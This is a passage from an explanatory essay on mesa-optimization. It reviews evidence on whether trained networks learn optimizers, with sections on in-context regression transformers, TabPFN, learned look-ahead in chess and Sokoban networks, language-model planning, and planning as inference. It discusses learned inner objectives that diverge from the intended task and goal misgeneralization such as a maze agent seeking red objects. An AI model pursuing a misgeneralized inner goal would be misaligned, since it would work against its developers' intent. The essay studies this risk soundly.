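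Deeper networks are more plausibly doing gradient descent, since each layer can respond to the error left by earlier layers. With two or five linear layers, the networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behaviour matched GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also rescales the inputs in every layer to correct for uneven curvature. To match the five-layer network, the experimenters had to tune ten numbers, a learning rate and a correction for each layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights with the same simple rescaling no longer worked, so the evidence for the deeper networks was mostly behavioural. The match was also worse when the networks used softmax and the other standard components.

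### The dispute over which algorithm it is

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that proving a transformer can run an algorithm doesn't show that training finds it. Akyürek and colleagues had proved that a transformer can take gradient steps and that it can compute the ridge regression solution by updating it one example at a time.

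They looked for traces of these calculations in the activations, using small networks as probes instead of linear read-outs. The probes recovered the sum of the products of x and y (8 in the slope example) from about the seventh layer, and the least-squares weights (1.6 in the example) from about the twelfth. They did much worse at recovering the sum of products from a network trained on one fixed function, where learning from the examples was unnecessary. The order fits a formula that adds up products and then divides, but it also fits gradient descent from zero, which begins with the same sum.

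*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method rather than gradient descent. A second-order method uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. One such method finds the reciprocal of 6 by repeatedly replacing a guess $a$ with $a(2 - 6a)$, then multiplies the reciprocal by 8 to get the posterior mean. The table compares this method with gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1.

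| Round | Slope from gradient descent | Slope from the second-order method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.248 | 1.299 |
| 4 | 1.299 | 1.332 |

The correct slope is 1.333. Each additional round of the second-order method has the same effect as doubling the number of gradient steps, so four rounds are equivalent to eight steps. An experimenter can therefore read out a prediction after each layer of a transformer and see how quickly the error falls. That rate is better evidence of which method the transformer uses than the final answer, which is nearly the same for both.

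The positions are closer than the titles suggest. GD++ and preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales each step, both correct for curvature and lie somewhere between plain gradient descent and a full second-order method. The debate has also extended beyond linear models. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples by kernel gradient descent, which can fit curved boundaries by measuring similarities between examples.

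These methods all produce regression weights, or predictions equivalent to them, that fit the examples given. For the question of whether a general procedure must be an optimizer, this similarity matters more than which method is right.

### Judging the word "mesa-optimization"

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues used the term in the title of a 2023 paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They explain that they chose it to emphasize that the network acquires the mechanism through training rather than having it by design.

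This time nobody trained the network on regression problems. It had to predict the next element of a sequence in which, in the simplest case, each element was a fixed linear function of the one before plus noise. To predict well, a network can treat each pair of neighbours as an example and fit a table of weights $\Phi$ to them by reducing

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

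where $s_{t'}$ is the element at step $t'$. The researchers call this the mesa-objective.

Several results support their account. The first layer of a trained transformer copied each element next to its successor, forming the pairs the regression needs. Across later layers, probes predicted the next element with increasing accuracy, as one would expect if the layers were gradually improving a fit. A standard seven-layer transformer had almost the same error as seven steps of the proposed algorithm. This match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the network.

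For deep networks with only linear attention, they could also replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with an expression containing 16, with almost no loss of accuracy. The learned procedure can therefore be described with far fewer numbers than the network has weights, which fits the compression argument. But they found the short expression hard to interpret as any particular optimizer, so they used probes for these networks too.

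Whether this satisfies the 2019 definition depends on what counts as search. The layers apply a fixed number of corrections, about one per layer, each based on the remaining errors. They do not compute the error of several candidates and keep the best one. On a generous reading, using the direction in which a score improves counts as search, which would make the deeper networks optimizers. A single layer that starts from zero is a doubtful case, since its only "step" is a weighted sum.

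If the generous reading is right, the candidates are tables of regression weights, scored by their error on examples already in the input. The procedure is then a search over hypotheses, like variational inference, and these experiments provide no evidence of a goal in the world.

The inner objective can still be wrong for the task. von Oswald and colleagues tested their sequence-trained networks on ordinary regression problems, written as x, y, x, y. The first layer paired every element with the next, as it had in training, so it also paired each y with the unrelated x that followed.

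In the slope example, the sequence 1, 2, 2, 3 then contains a false example, (2, 2), between the two real ones, so the ridge formula gives 12/10 = 1.2 instead of 1.33. The networks' predictions were worse than they could have been, and for a few examples they got worse before improving, which the researchers also trace to the false pairs. This is a mismatch between a learned objective and the task, of the general kind that the 2019 paper warned about. It produces a poor estimate because the mistaken objective still measures only fit.

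### How many tasks it takes to learn a general method

The experiments so far compare trained networks with known methods. Other experiments varied the number of distinct functions used in training, which comes closer to testing whether variety leads a network to learn a general procedure, as both 2019 arguments predict. Garg and colleagues found that about 1,000 distinct functions were enough for some in-context learning, and that with 10,000 the error was close to that of a network trained with no limit on the number of functions.

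Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied the change more closely in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). They used noisy linear functions with eight inputs and varied the number of training functions from a handful to about a million. They compared each network with two ideal predictors. One is optimal if the function must be one of the training functions, and it weights each by its posterior probability. The other, ridge regression, is optimal if the function may be any draw from the bell curve.

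Suppose training had used only two lines, with slopes 1 and 2. Given the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), the posterior probability is 0.38 for slope 1 and 0.62 for slope 2, so the first predictor estimates a slope of 1.62. Ridge regression estimates 1.33. If the true slope is 5, ridge regression will come close to it after enough examples, but the first predictor can never estimate a slope above 2.

Networks trained on few functions behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new functions. Somewhere between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ training functions (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), their behavior shifted close to ridge regression. The first predictor is better on the training functions because it uses the correct prior. The networks above the threshold therefore generalized by departing from the best solution to their training problem, which is why the title says "non-Bayesian". They were still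 close to Bayesian inference under the broader prior.

Raventós and colleagues also found that a penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, which suggests that some preference for simple networks helps produce the general method. Ivan Vendrov had mentioned the same penalty when he argued that training favours small weights rather than short descriptions, so the finding does not answer his objection.

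Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat a network in training as a mixture of a memorizing predictor and a general one. Each predictor's share depends on how well it fits the training data and how complex it is. The general predictor uses the ridge formula, whose length is fixed, while the memorizing predictor needs a list that grows with every function added. For $2^{15}$ functions with eight weights each, that list contains 262,144 numbers.

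To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the memorizing predictor saves 0.01 bits per training sequence but takes 10,000 extra bits to write down. The savings offset the extra length after a million sequences. With ten times as many functions, the predictor takes 100,000 extra bits, and it may save only 0.005 bits per sequence because a larger collection of functions looks more like the whole bell curve. It then needs 20 million sequences, 20 times as many. On this account, a network may generalize first and memorize later, and the delay should grow faster than the number of functions. In the actual model, the evidence from further training also counts for less and less.

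Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on linear regression, a classification task and a task of drawing balls from urns. Their model predicted the transformers' outputs very accurately throughout training, without access to the weights. This is some of the best evidence for the second step of the compression argument, that training favours simple algorithms. It isn't conclusive, because they built a preference for simplicity into the model and fitted the strength of that preference to the data. Another cause whose effect grew in the same way with the number of functions could produce the same curves.

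In both studies, variety moved the networks from one form of inference to another, but neither study found that it produced a planner. The more general form looked less like a comparison of candidates. A predictor that weighs two stored lines has to score both, while the ridge formula computes only one slope. However, both studies describe behaviour, so a network above the threshold might still reach the ridge answer by reducing an error step by step across its layers. As with the maze solver, the task also determined part of the result, in this case because the networks had to output predictions rather than moves.

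### Networks with a known method of inference

We can avoid guessing what a network has learned by building part of the inference procedure into it. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) do this in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*. They aim to infer a posterior over all the weights of a small neural network from a dataset, which is harder than estimating a single slope.

For each layer except the last, a helper network turns every example into an artificial observation with its own noise level. A version of the formula from the slope example then gives the posterior for that layer's weights, and the program draws a sample from it before moving to the next layer. The last layer can use the real observations. The helper networks and the prior come from training on many datasets, but for a new dataset the program takes no gradient steps and doesn't compare sets of weights.

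The formula can also be applied to part of the data at a time. Given only the point (1, 2), the posterior for the slope has mean 1 and variance 1/2. Using this posterior as the prior for the point (2, 3) gives a mean of 8/6 and a variance of 1/6, the same as before. Rochussen and Fortuin use this property to process datasets too large to fit in memory.

Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, instead add repetition. They note that most amortized methods can take in only a limited amount of data at a time. In one version of their method, a transformer receives its current prediction and a fresh batch of examples, and returns a revised prediction. On regression with 100 inputs, the error fell from 14.8 after one round to 4.7 after ten. On a version of handwritten digit recognition with shuffled labels, it fell from about 25% to 10%. They describe the gains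 as consistent, but there were exceptions, including a test on working out the order of causes, where the error fell from 0.51 after one round to 0.33 after five, then rose to 0.61 after ten.

This process refines an answer over several rounds, so it looks like optimization from the outside. In each round, the program replaces its old prediction with a new one, without scoring the two to choose the better. Training has made the new prediction likely to be an improvement.

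Another version estimates the weights of a fixed model and can receive gradients, the raw examples or both. On regression, gradients alone gave an error of 51.3 after one round, compared with 16.3 for the raw examples, possibly because a gradient alone may not determine the answer. In the slope problem, the gradient at zero is −8 both for the points (1, 2) and (2, 3) and for the single point (1, 8), but the correct slopes are 1.33 and 4. On a harder task with photographs, gradients did better than raw examples. Descent is useful in some problems and wasteful in others, which is another reason not to assume that training will always produce it.

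### TabPFN

This approach has had its largest practical success in predicting entries in tables. A table might have a row for each patient, columns for test results and a final column for whether the patient has a disease. The usual method explicitly searches over hypotheses by fitting a new model to every table, often after trying many settings and keeping those that do best on held-out rows.

A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained on artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior, and it replaces this search with amortized inference. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described the best known one, TabPFN, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025). To make each training table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, generates rows from it and hides some of the answers. The transformer predicts the hidden answers and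 is scored with a logarithmic penalty, as in the drawer example. This penalty trains it to predict a whole probability distribution, including the spread, which squared error does not.

Training used about 130 million such tables. Given a real table, the trained transformer processes all the labelled rows and the new ones together and outputs predictions for the new rows in a forward pass, without changing its weights. In practice, the software averages the predictions from a few passes over rearranged copies of the table.

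On classification benchmarks with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest other methods given four hours for tuning. A single trained procedure therefore did better than an explicit search carried out afresh for each table. Hollmann and colleagues also scored the methods on a scale from 0 for the worst on each table to 1 for the best. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost, the next best, averaged 0.752. This scale exaggerates small differences when all the methods do about equally well, but the result is still impressive.

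It can only handle tables up to a limited size, and its memory use grows with the table. It can also make predictions more slowly than a fitted CatBoost model. Its accuracy depends on whether real tables resemble the artificial ones it was trained on, which is the usual weakness of amortized inference.

TabPFN-2.5, which Prior Labs released in November 2025, raised the intended maximum table size to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. According to its developers' technical report, it matched the accuracy of AutoGluon, a program that had spent four hours tuning and combining many models, including the previous TabPFN. In the same report, it beat the default version of XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, in every comparison on classification tables within the old size limits and in 87% of comparisons on larger ones. Prior Labs also offers a variant with further training on real tables, so its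 success doesn't come from artificial data alone.

Much less is known about how TabPFN computes its answers. Its training target is the posterior probabilities of the missing entries, averaged over every causal network that the prior allows. Training on artificial tables is consequence-invariant, like the drawer example. But many algorithms are compatible with that target. TabPFN might fit something like a regression in its layers, compare new rows with similar old ones, or combine several methods depending on the table.

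On the slope problem, researchers could test the small transformers against an exact formula and a short list of textbook algorithms. Those tests are hard to repeat with TabPFN because no practical formula gives the exact posterior for its prior. A mismatch with any one algorithm could therefore mean that the network uses a different algorithm or uses that one imperfectly.

Mittal and colleagues call both in-context learning and some prior-data fitted networks implicit, meaning that one network handles the dataset and the question together. They note that it is hard to tell which of the network's activations describe the dataset and which belong to the prediction. Some studies have recovered gradient descent in such networks under particular assumptions, but Mittal and colleagues consider it unclear how far those findings extend.

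## Networks that learn to look ahead

Each move a game-playing network makes changes the position it faces next, whereas the numbers that the regression transformers produced had no effect on the next question. Researchers have looked inside two game-playing networks, one for chess and one for a box-pushing puzzle, and found something much closer to a search over actions than anything in the regression experiments. No programmer had built a search into either network, so what they found must have come from training.

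### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero has two parts. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses these outputs to explore continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. On its own, the network picks each move in a single forward pass, but it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as one position in a sequence, much as a language model treats words, so the researchers could examine what it stores on a particular square.

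The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles, each with one winning line, that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations on h4 should affect that choice.

To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. Copying the activations for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the squares of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on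 average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

One attention head often passes information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In another experiment, setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

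The interventions are stronger evidence than the probe. Jenner told Daniel Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that the effects were often large where they appeared, but that some puzzles showed none. The puzzles were also unusually hard, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

### Does it compare lines of play?

A network could look ahead without searching. It could represent the rook's checkmate on h4 and use it to choose the knight move without evaluating any other first move. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle and say that they did not test for search. In the interview, Jenner described two possibilities that their experiments cannot distinguish. The network might start from a promising checkmate and find the moves that prepare it, or it might compare several first moves by evaluating what could follow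 each one.

Jenner also described an unpublished test on a few positions with two ways to start a checkmate. Interfering with one of them left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, while interfering with both lowered it sharply. This is consistent with the network taking the better of two options, but a few hand-made positions are not much evidence.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. Part of this effect is automatic, since the probabilities of the first moves have to add up to one. But the result still suggests that the network represents both lines at once and that each supports its own first move.

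Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, with the seventh near the limit. The same attention head responded to similar arrangements of squares whether they came early or late in the sequence, which suggests a general mechanism. But Cruz says the results cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### The labels in chess training

The version of Leela in these experiments learned from records of searches guided by an earlier network. The engine visits a move more often if the network already favours it or if the positions that follow look more promising, then plays the move with the most visits. If the knight move gets 80 visits out of 100 and a quieter move gets 20, the network's training targets for them are 0.8 and 0.2. A logarithmic penalty scores its answer against those targets, as in the drawer example.

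Training on prediction thus taught the network to look ahead. Because the training data were fixed, this looks like consequence-invariant training, yet it produced machinery for weighing future moves. It did so because each label summarizes a search for winning moves, and a network that has to predict the result of a search in one pass can do better by carrying out some of the same computation. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue with habryka, dxu makes this argument about AlphaZero, on which Leela is modelled.

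Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer on evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches. Their network plays strong chess without an added search program. In Millidge's terms it is an amortized player, because it learned from solved cases. Its play doesn't show that chess can do without search, because the network's own layers might carry out a search. Jenner and colleagues note that this network resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may look ahead internally too. Both networks learned from labels supplied by a searching program, so neither shows what chess training would produce without one.

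### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid until each stands on a target. The player cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network in the following studies uses a 2019 design by Arthur Guez and colleagues. It runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move.

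Unlike Leela's network, the Sokoban network had no search to imitate. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a planning program or a simulator of the game. It lost 0.1 points of reward for every step, gained 1 for putting a box on a target, lost 1 for removing one and gained 10 for finishing the level.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that a network of this kind forms internal plans that predict the long-term effects of its actions and influence what it does. They compare its procedure to bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal. They also report preliminary evidence that a network without recurrence plans step by step across its layers. Leela's network also lacks recurrence, so a fixed number of layers seems to allow at least a short look-ahead,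 despite critics' doubts about search in such networks.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguished a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They trained a linear probe to predict which way each box would move, and it was over 90% accurate 50 steps ahead. When they edited the activations to make the probe indicate another direction, the agent's action changed to match in 49% of cases. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three other directions worked without obviously trapping the box.

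Giving the network extra time to compute, by showing it the opening position for six steps before letting it act, increased its success rate by 4.7%. The benefit came largely from avoiding early mistakes. On the levels it solved only with the extra time, the network without that time pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too soon.

Early in a level, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, which gave it more time to plan but reduced its reward with every step. Its internal plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and giving it six thinking steps without a penalty removed about 75% of the early circles. A four-step circle loses 0.4 reward and finishing a level earns 10, so the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about four percentage points.

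Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They could not find a stored value for each plan or a step that compared plans. The levels that needed more thinking time also did not tend to be those on which A* explores more positions.

### How the Sokoban network chooses a route

A year later, many of the same researchers found a comparison step. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan directly from the network's activations, without a probe. The network keeps many copies of the grid, called channels, and most of the important ones correspond to a direction. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will later go right. From the weights between these channels, they worked out how the network builds a route:

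1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It prefers straight lines.
3. Where a route hits an obstacle, it places negative values, which spread back along the route and erase the last part of it.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

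The experimenters checked this by interfering with the network. Erasing what the 59 route channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. They also built a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared in the activations at first, and the slightly stronger one soon took over. When the experimenters cut the connections between the competing directions, both routes stayed active. They found the same selection mechanism in four separately trained networks.

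The network compares candidate parts of routes and chooses among them, so it is searching over actions. Von Oswald and colleagues called their regression transformers mesa-optimizers, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not consider those transformers agentic. They say their own network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, which is a reasonable claim by the 2019 definition. The main reservation is that the network's objective is hard to identify. The values in the channels partly record the route and partly score it, and no single number represents the reward that a whole plan would earn.

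### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models are a less clear case because their outputs are words that people might have written. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a model picks a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it. This could mean that the model plans the line, or that it predicts text by poets who plan and guessing the rhyme helps it do so.

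Suppose a first line ends in "light", and poets follow it with a line ending in "night" 70% of the time and in "flight" 30% of the time. Suppose also that "stars" is the first word of 20% of the "night" lines and 2% of the "flight" lines. The best probability for "stars" is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.146. Representing the possible rhymes before the line begins can therefore help a predictor choose this probability, even though it outputs only the next word.

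The same predictor can also write the poem. If the program that draws words from its predictions happens to draw "stars", the probability of "night" rises from 0.7 to about 0.96, and the later words will usually lead to "night". Each step is an inference about how such poems continue, though the finished line looks as if someone chose the rhyme first. Demski thinks results of this kind can be purely epistemic, meaning they may concern only the model's predictions and not a goal it is pursuing.

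Changing the rhyme inside the model and watching the line change would not decide between the readings, since the model uses the rhyme in both. How often the model fails to rhyme might be more informative. If 10% of the poets' second lines fail to rhyme, a pure predictor's lines should fail about as often, while a model that aims to rhyme should do better. Even if the model did better, the cause could be further training that rewarded good verse. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that the explanations in the Anthropic work are local to the prompts studied, whereas an explanation based on weights applies to every input.

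### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A transformer can use activations from earlier words when it predicts later ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two reasons why those activations might contain information about later words. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help later, even though it doesn't help predict the next word. In the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the network computes only what helps predict the next word, and the same information happens to be useful later.

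"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests two explanations for why a network's computation at one word helps it predict later words. The network may have learned to prepare for those words, which the paper calls pre-caching, or the features it uses to predict the next word may also happen to be useful later. The paper separates the two by changing how training assigns credit. Normally, an error on a later word also adjusts the computation at earlier words. "Myopic" training blocks this influence, so the network has no incentive to prepare for later words. If a myopically trained network predicts much worse than a normally trained one, the normal one must rely on pre-caching.

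They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task that required preparation. They found much less in small language models such as GPT-2, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation, but pre-caching became more important in larger models. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also concludes that how far ahead a model looks depends on the task. Models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few symbols, while those trained on a path-finding task carried much more about distant ones.

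Even clear cases of pre-caching are not planning in the sense that matters for safety. During ordinary text prediction, the later words come from a fixed document, so the network can improve its accuracy by preparing to predict them but cannot steer the document towards words that are easier to predict. Pre-caching therefore shows that training can reward computation that makes later predictions more accurate.

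### Could a model of planners become a planner?

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that tasks that involve modelling humans may encourage mesa-optimizers. People pursue goals, so a network that predicts them well may need machinery for working out what someone with a given goal would do. The network might then reuse that machinery to choose its own outputs.

A network could plausibly learn to look ahead from prediction alone, since working out which moves are good helps it predict the next move in a strong player's game. For Leela's network, predicting a searching player is the same task as playing well, because the engine uses the prediction to guide its own move. A language model has to represent many authors with different aims. To reuse any look-ahead it had learned, it would have to apply it to a goal other than the one it attributes to the author, and then choose its words based on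 the result.

In their dialogue, habryka says such machinery could probably be repurposed fairly easily, for example if training began to reward whole answers instead of single words. But habryka admits having a lot of trouble making the argument explicit, and the chess and Sokoban experiments don't test it.

Several findings would support the idea that a model plans using components it first learned for predicting planners in text. If an experimenter disabled the components that a model uses to predict what a planner in a story will do, the model's own performance on planning tasks should collapse while its other abilities survive. Putting a different goal into those components should change the model's own plan to match. One could also compare two models, one of which had seen far less text about people pursuing goals. If the model that had seen more of this text learned to plan from much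 less reward, that would suggest it had started with usable parts. A well-written plan would not be enough evidence, since the model could be imitating the many plans in its training text.

### Outside the training cases

A network that chooses well in training may still choose badly elsewhere. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's network chose badly in many puzzles. They converted the activations after each layer into moves, as if that layer were the last. In these puzzles, the correct move appeared in a middle layer but was not the final answer.

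They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". The network's look-ahead machinery still worked normally on them, and probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

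Sandmann and colleagues ran the original search on these puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target was not at fault. Such positions had probably never come up in training. The preference for safe moves was presumably useful in ordinary games, and the network carried it over to rare positions where it was wrong. Yet the network's own estimate of winning chances favored the correct move in 97% of cases. This network therefore doesn't have one objective that governs every output, and finding a search inside it isn't enough to predict what it will play.

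In the Sokoban network, the planning procedure carried over better than the reward. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues replaced the last part of the network, which accepted only 10 × 10 grids, and it then solved 64 of 484 levels that were both wider and taller. It handled simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16 and above, regardless of how much computing time it had. In the later study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the agent solved a 40 × 40 level.

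Each step reduces the reward, so a ten-step route earns 0.4 less than a six-step one, but the route channels do not represent this difference. The network usually takes the shorter route anyway because the marks along it connect the box and the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They describe the mismatch as benign, and it is much milder than the maze agent's, which learned to look for red objects instead of doors. The agent still pushes boxes onto targets, just as Leela's network still plays to win at chess, though too cautiously.

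### Moves and winning

The chess and Sokoban networks output moves, and their labels or rewards depend on how well those moves turn out. Estimating the bias of a coin has neither feature. The Sokoban network receives a reward directly for finishing a level, while the chess network's labels depend on outcomes indirectly, because they come from a search that favours winning.

However, look-ahead can also help a network produce outputs other than moves. Leela's network also predicts the result of the game, and its training compares this prediction with actual results. A position's likely result depends on what good players will do next, and Jenner's test with two checkmates suggested that the prediction also takes future moves into account. As with the maze map that had missing squares, a search over moves can be part of an honest calculation of a probability.

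None of these studies isolated which feature causes the look-ahead. One test would be to train Leela's network on games between players who choose legal moves at random. The network would still output moves, but looking for a win would not help it predict them. If the look-ahead disappeared, the original training labels would be its likely cause.

In both games, the search also covers only what happens on the board. Training did not reward either network for affecting the person running the program or anything else outside the game, and none of the experiments found that the search included such effects.

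## Using a posterior to choose actions and observations

The chess and Sokoban networks learned to look ahead during training. An inference procedure can also select actions without such training if someone uses it to infer which action would best explain a success.

### Conditioning on success

In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) proposed treating actions as hidden variables, whose values are not observed. Each action has a prior probability, and a model gives the probabilities of its possible outcomes. The program computes the posterior probabilities of the actions, assuming that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps.

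Suppose a locksmith can try either of two methods to open a safe, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 30% of the time. The program first gives each method a probability of 0.5. It then assumes that the safe opens, so it multiplies these probabilities by the success rates to get 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. A locksmith who picked a method at random with these probabilities would open only 75% of safes, because they would use the worse method a quarter of the time. If the program instead assumes five independent successes with the same method, the odds in favor of the better method become $(0.9/0.3)^5 = 243$ to 1, a probability of about 99.6%. Raising the weights to a power had the same effect on the sampler.

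Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, describe another way to reach a firm choice, using each round's posterior as the prior for the next. For the safe, the odds triple every round, so five rounds also give 99.6%. With enough rounds, the procedure converges on the policy that earns the most reward. They suggest that brains may plan this way, which would make planning another case of the inference that neuroscientists already use to explain perception. However, they say that most work on the idea had been theoretical.

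The calculation for the safe is the same as the one for the drawer of coins. A detective who finds the safe open and wonders which method a burglar used would also get 0.75. The goal determines the question, which assumes a success that hasn't happened yet. The answer, like the string of turns in the maze, becomes a plan only when someone acts on it.

The question also determines which effects count. If "success" means only that the safe is open, destroying the contents doesn't count against a method. If it also means that the contents are intact, the ranking may change. The program gives no weight to outcomes that the question leaves out, so it won't try to bring them about, or to avoid them if they are harmful. It also doesn't choose the figure 0.75 for its effect on the locksmith.

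### Luck and choice

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, extends the method to rewards of different sizes and to long sequences of actions. His model adds an imaginary observation at every step that the step was "optimal". The probability of this observation is $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward for the step and is never positive. A reward of 0 gives a probability of 1, and a reward of −1 gives about 0.37. Given that every step was optimal, ordinary sum-product message passing, working backwards from the last step, gives the probability of each action in each state.

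This works well when every action has a certain result, but it can go badly wrong when chance is involved. Suppose a walker can go round a frozen lake, for a reward of −1, or cross the ice. Half the time the ice holds and the reward is 0, and half the time it breaks and the reward is −10. Crossing has an average reward of −5, much worse than −1. But its probability of being "optimal" is about 0.5, compared with 0.37 for walking round, so conditioning gives crossing a probability of 0.58. Multiplying all the rewards by five raises that probability to 0.99, when it should make the better action stand out more clearly.

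The program errs because it has assumed a good result. Given that the walker crossed and did well, the posterior probability that the ice held is over 99.99%. The procedure therefore treats luck almost as if the walker could choose it. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls this problem optimistic inference. The locksmith's calculation still ranks the method with the better chance first, because it involves only one choice and success is all-or-nothing.

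Levine's correction keeps the probabilities of chance events at their true values and lets only the policy vary. Let $Q$ be the score of an action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ the value of the state $s'$ that follows. Simple conditioning computes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{V(s')}\right]$$

while the corrected version computes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what may happen next. For crossing the ice, the first formula gives −0.69 and the second gives −5. With the second, the probability of crossing falls below 2%. Levine shows that the corrected procedure is a form of variational inference, in which the program looks for the closest match to the ideal distribution among those that leave the laws of the environment alone.

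Conditioning can also err in the opposite way, by treating a later choice as chance. Suppose one road leads to a junction where one turning always reaches the town and the other never does. A second road reaches the town 60% of the time. The best plan is to take the first road and turn correctly. But if the program gives equal priors to the two roads and to the two turnings, the first road succeeds only half the time, so its posterior probability is 0.45 and that of the second road is 0.55. Repeating the inference, as Botvinick and Toussaint describe, solves the problem. After one round the policy always takes the correct turning, and later rounds increasingly favour the first road.

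Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, argue that planning is a distinct type of inference. For a goal that counts only at the end, their program works backwards with the rule

$$m(x_t) = \max_{a_t} \sum_{x_{t+1}} P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)\, m(x_{t+1})$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. It adds up over chance outcomes, as sum-product does, and takes the maximum over actions, as max-product does. At the junction the maximum is 1, so the first road scores 1 and the second 0.6.

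Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues classify Attias's method as taking the maximum over everything, which finds only the single most probable sequence of events that ends in success. This method would choose an action that succeeds in one way, with probability 0.4, over an action that succeeds in ten ways with probability 0.09 each, although the second works 90% of the time. It agrees with a method that compares total probabilities of success when the results of actions are certain. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also compared several types of inference on 5,000 small artificial decision problems. Their approximate planning method did best when the results of actions were very random, while exact versions of the older methods did better when the results were nearly certain.

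So the locksmith's case is special, because an ordinary inference program is enough by itself. In general, a planner has to treat the variables it controls differently from those it doesn't, and the designer has to add this distinction because an ordinary posterior calculation doesn't make it.

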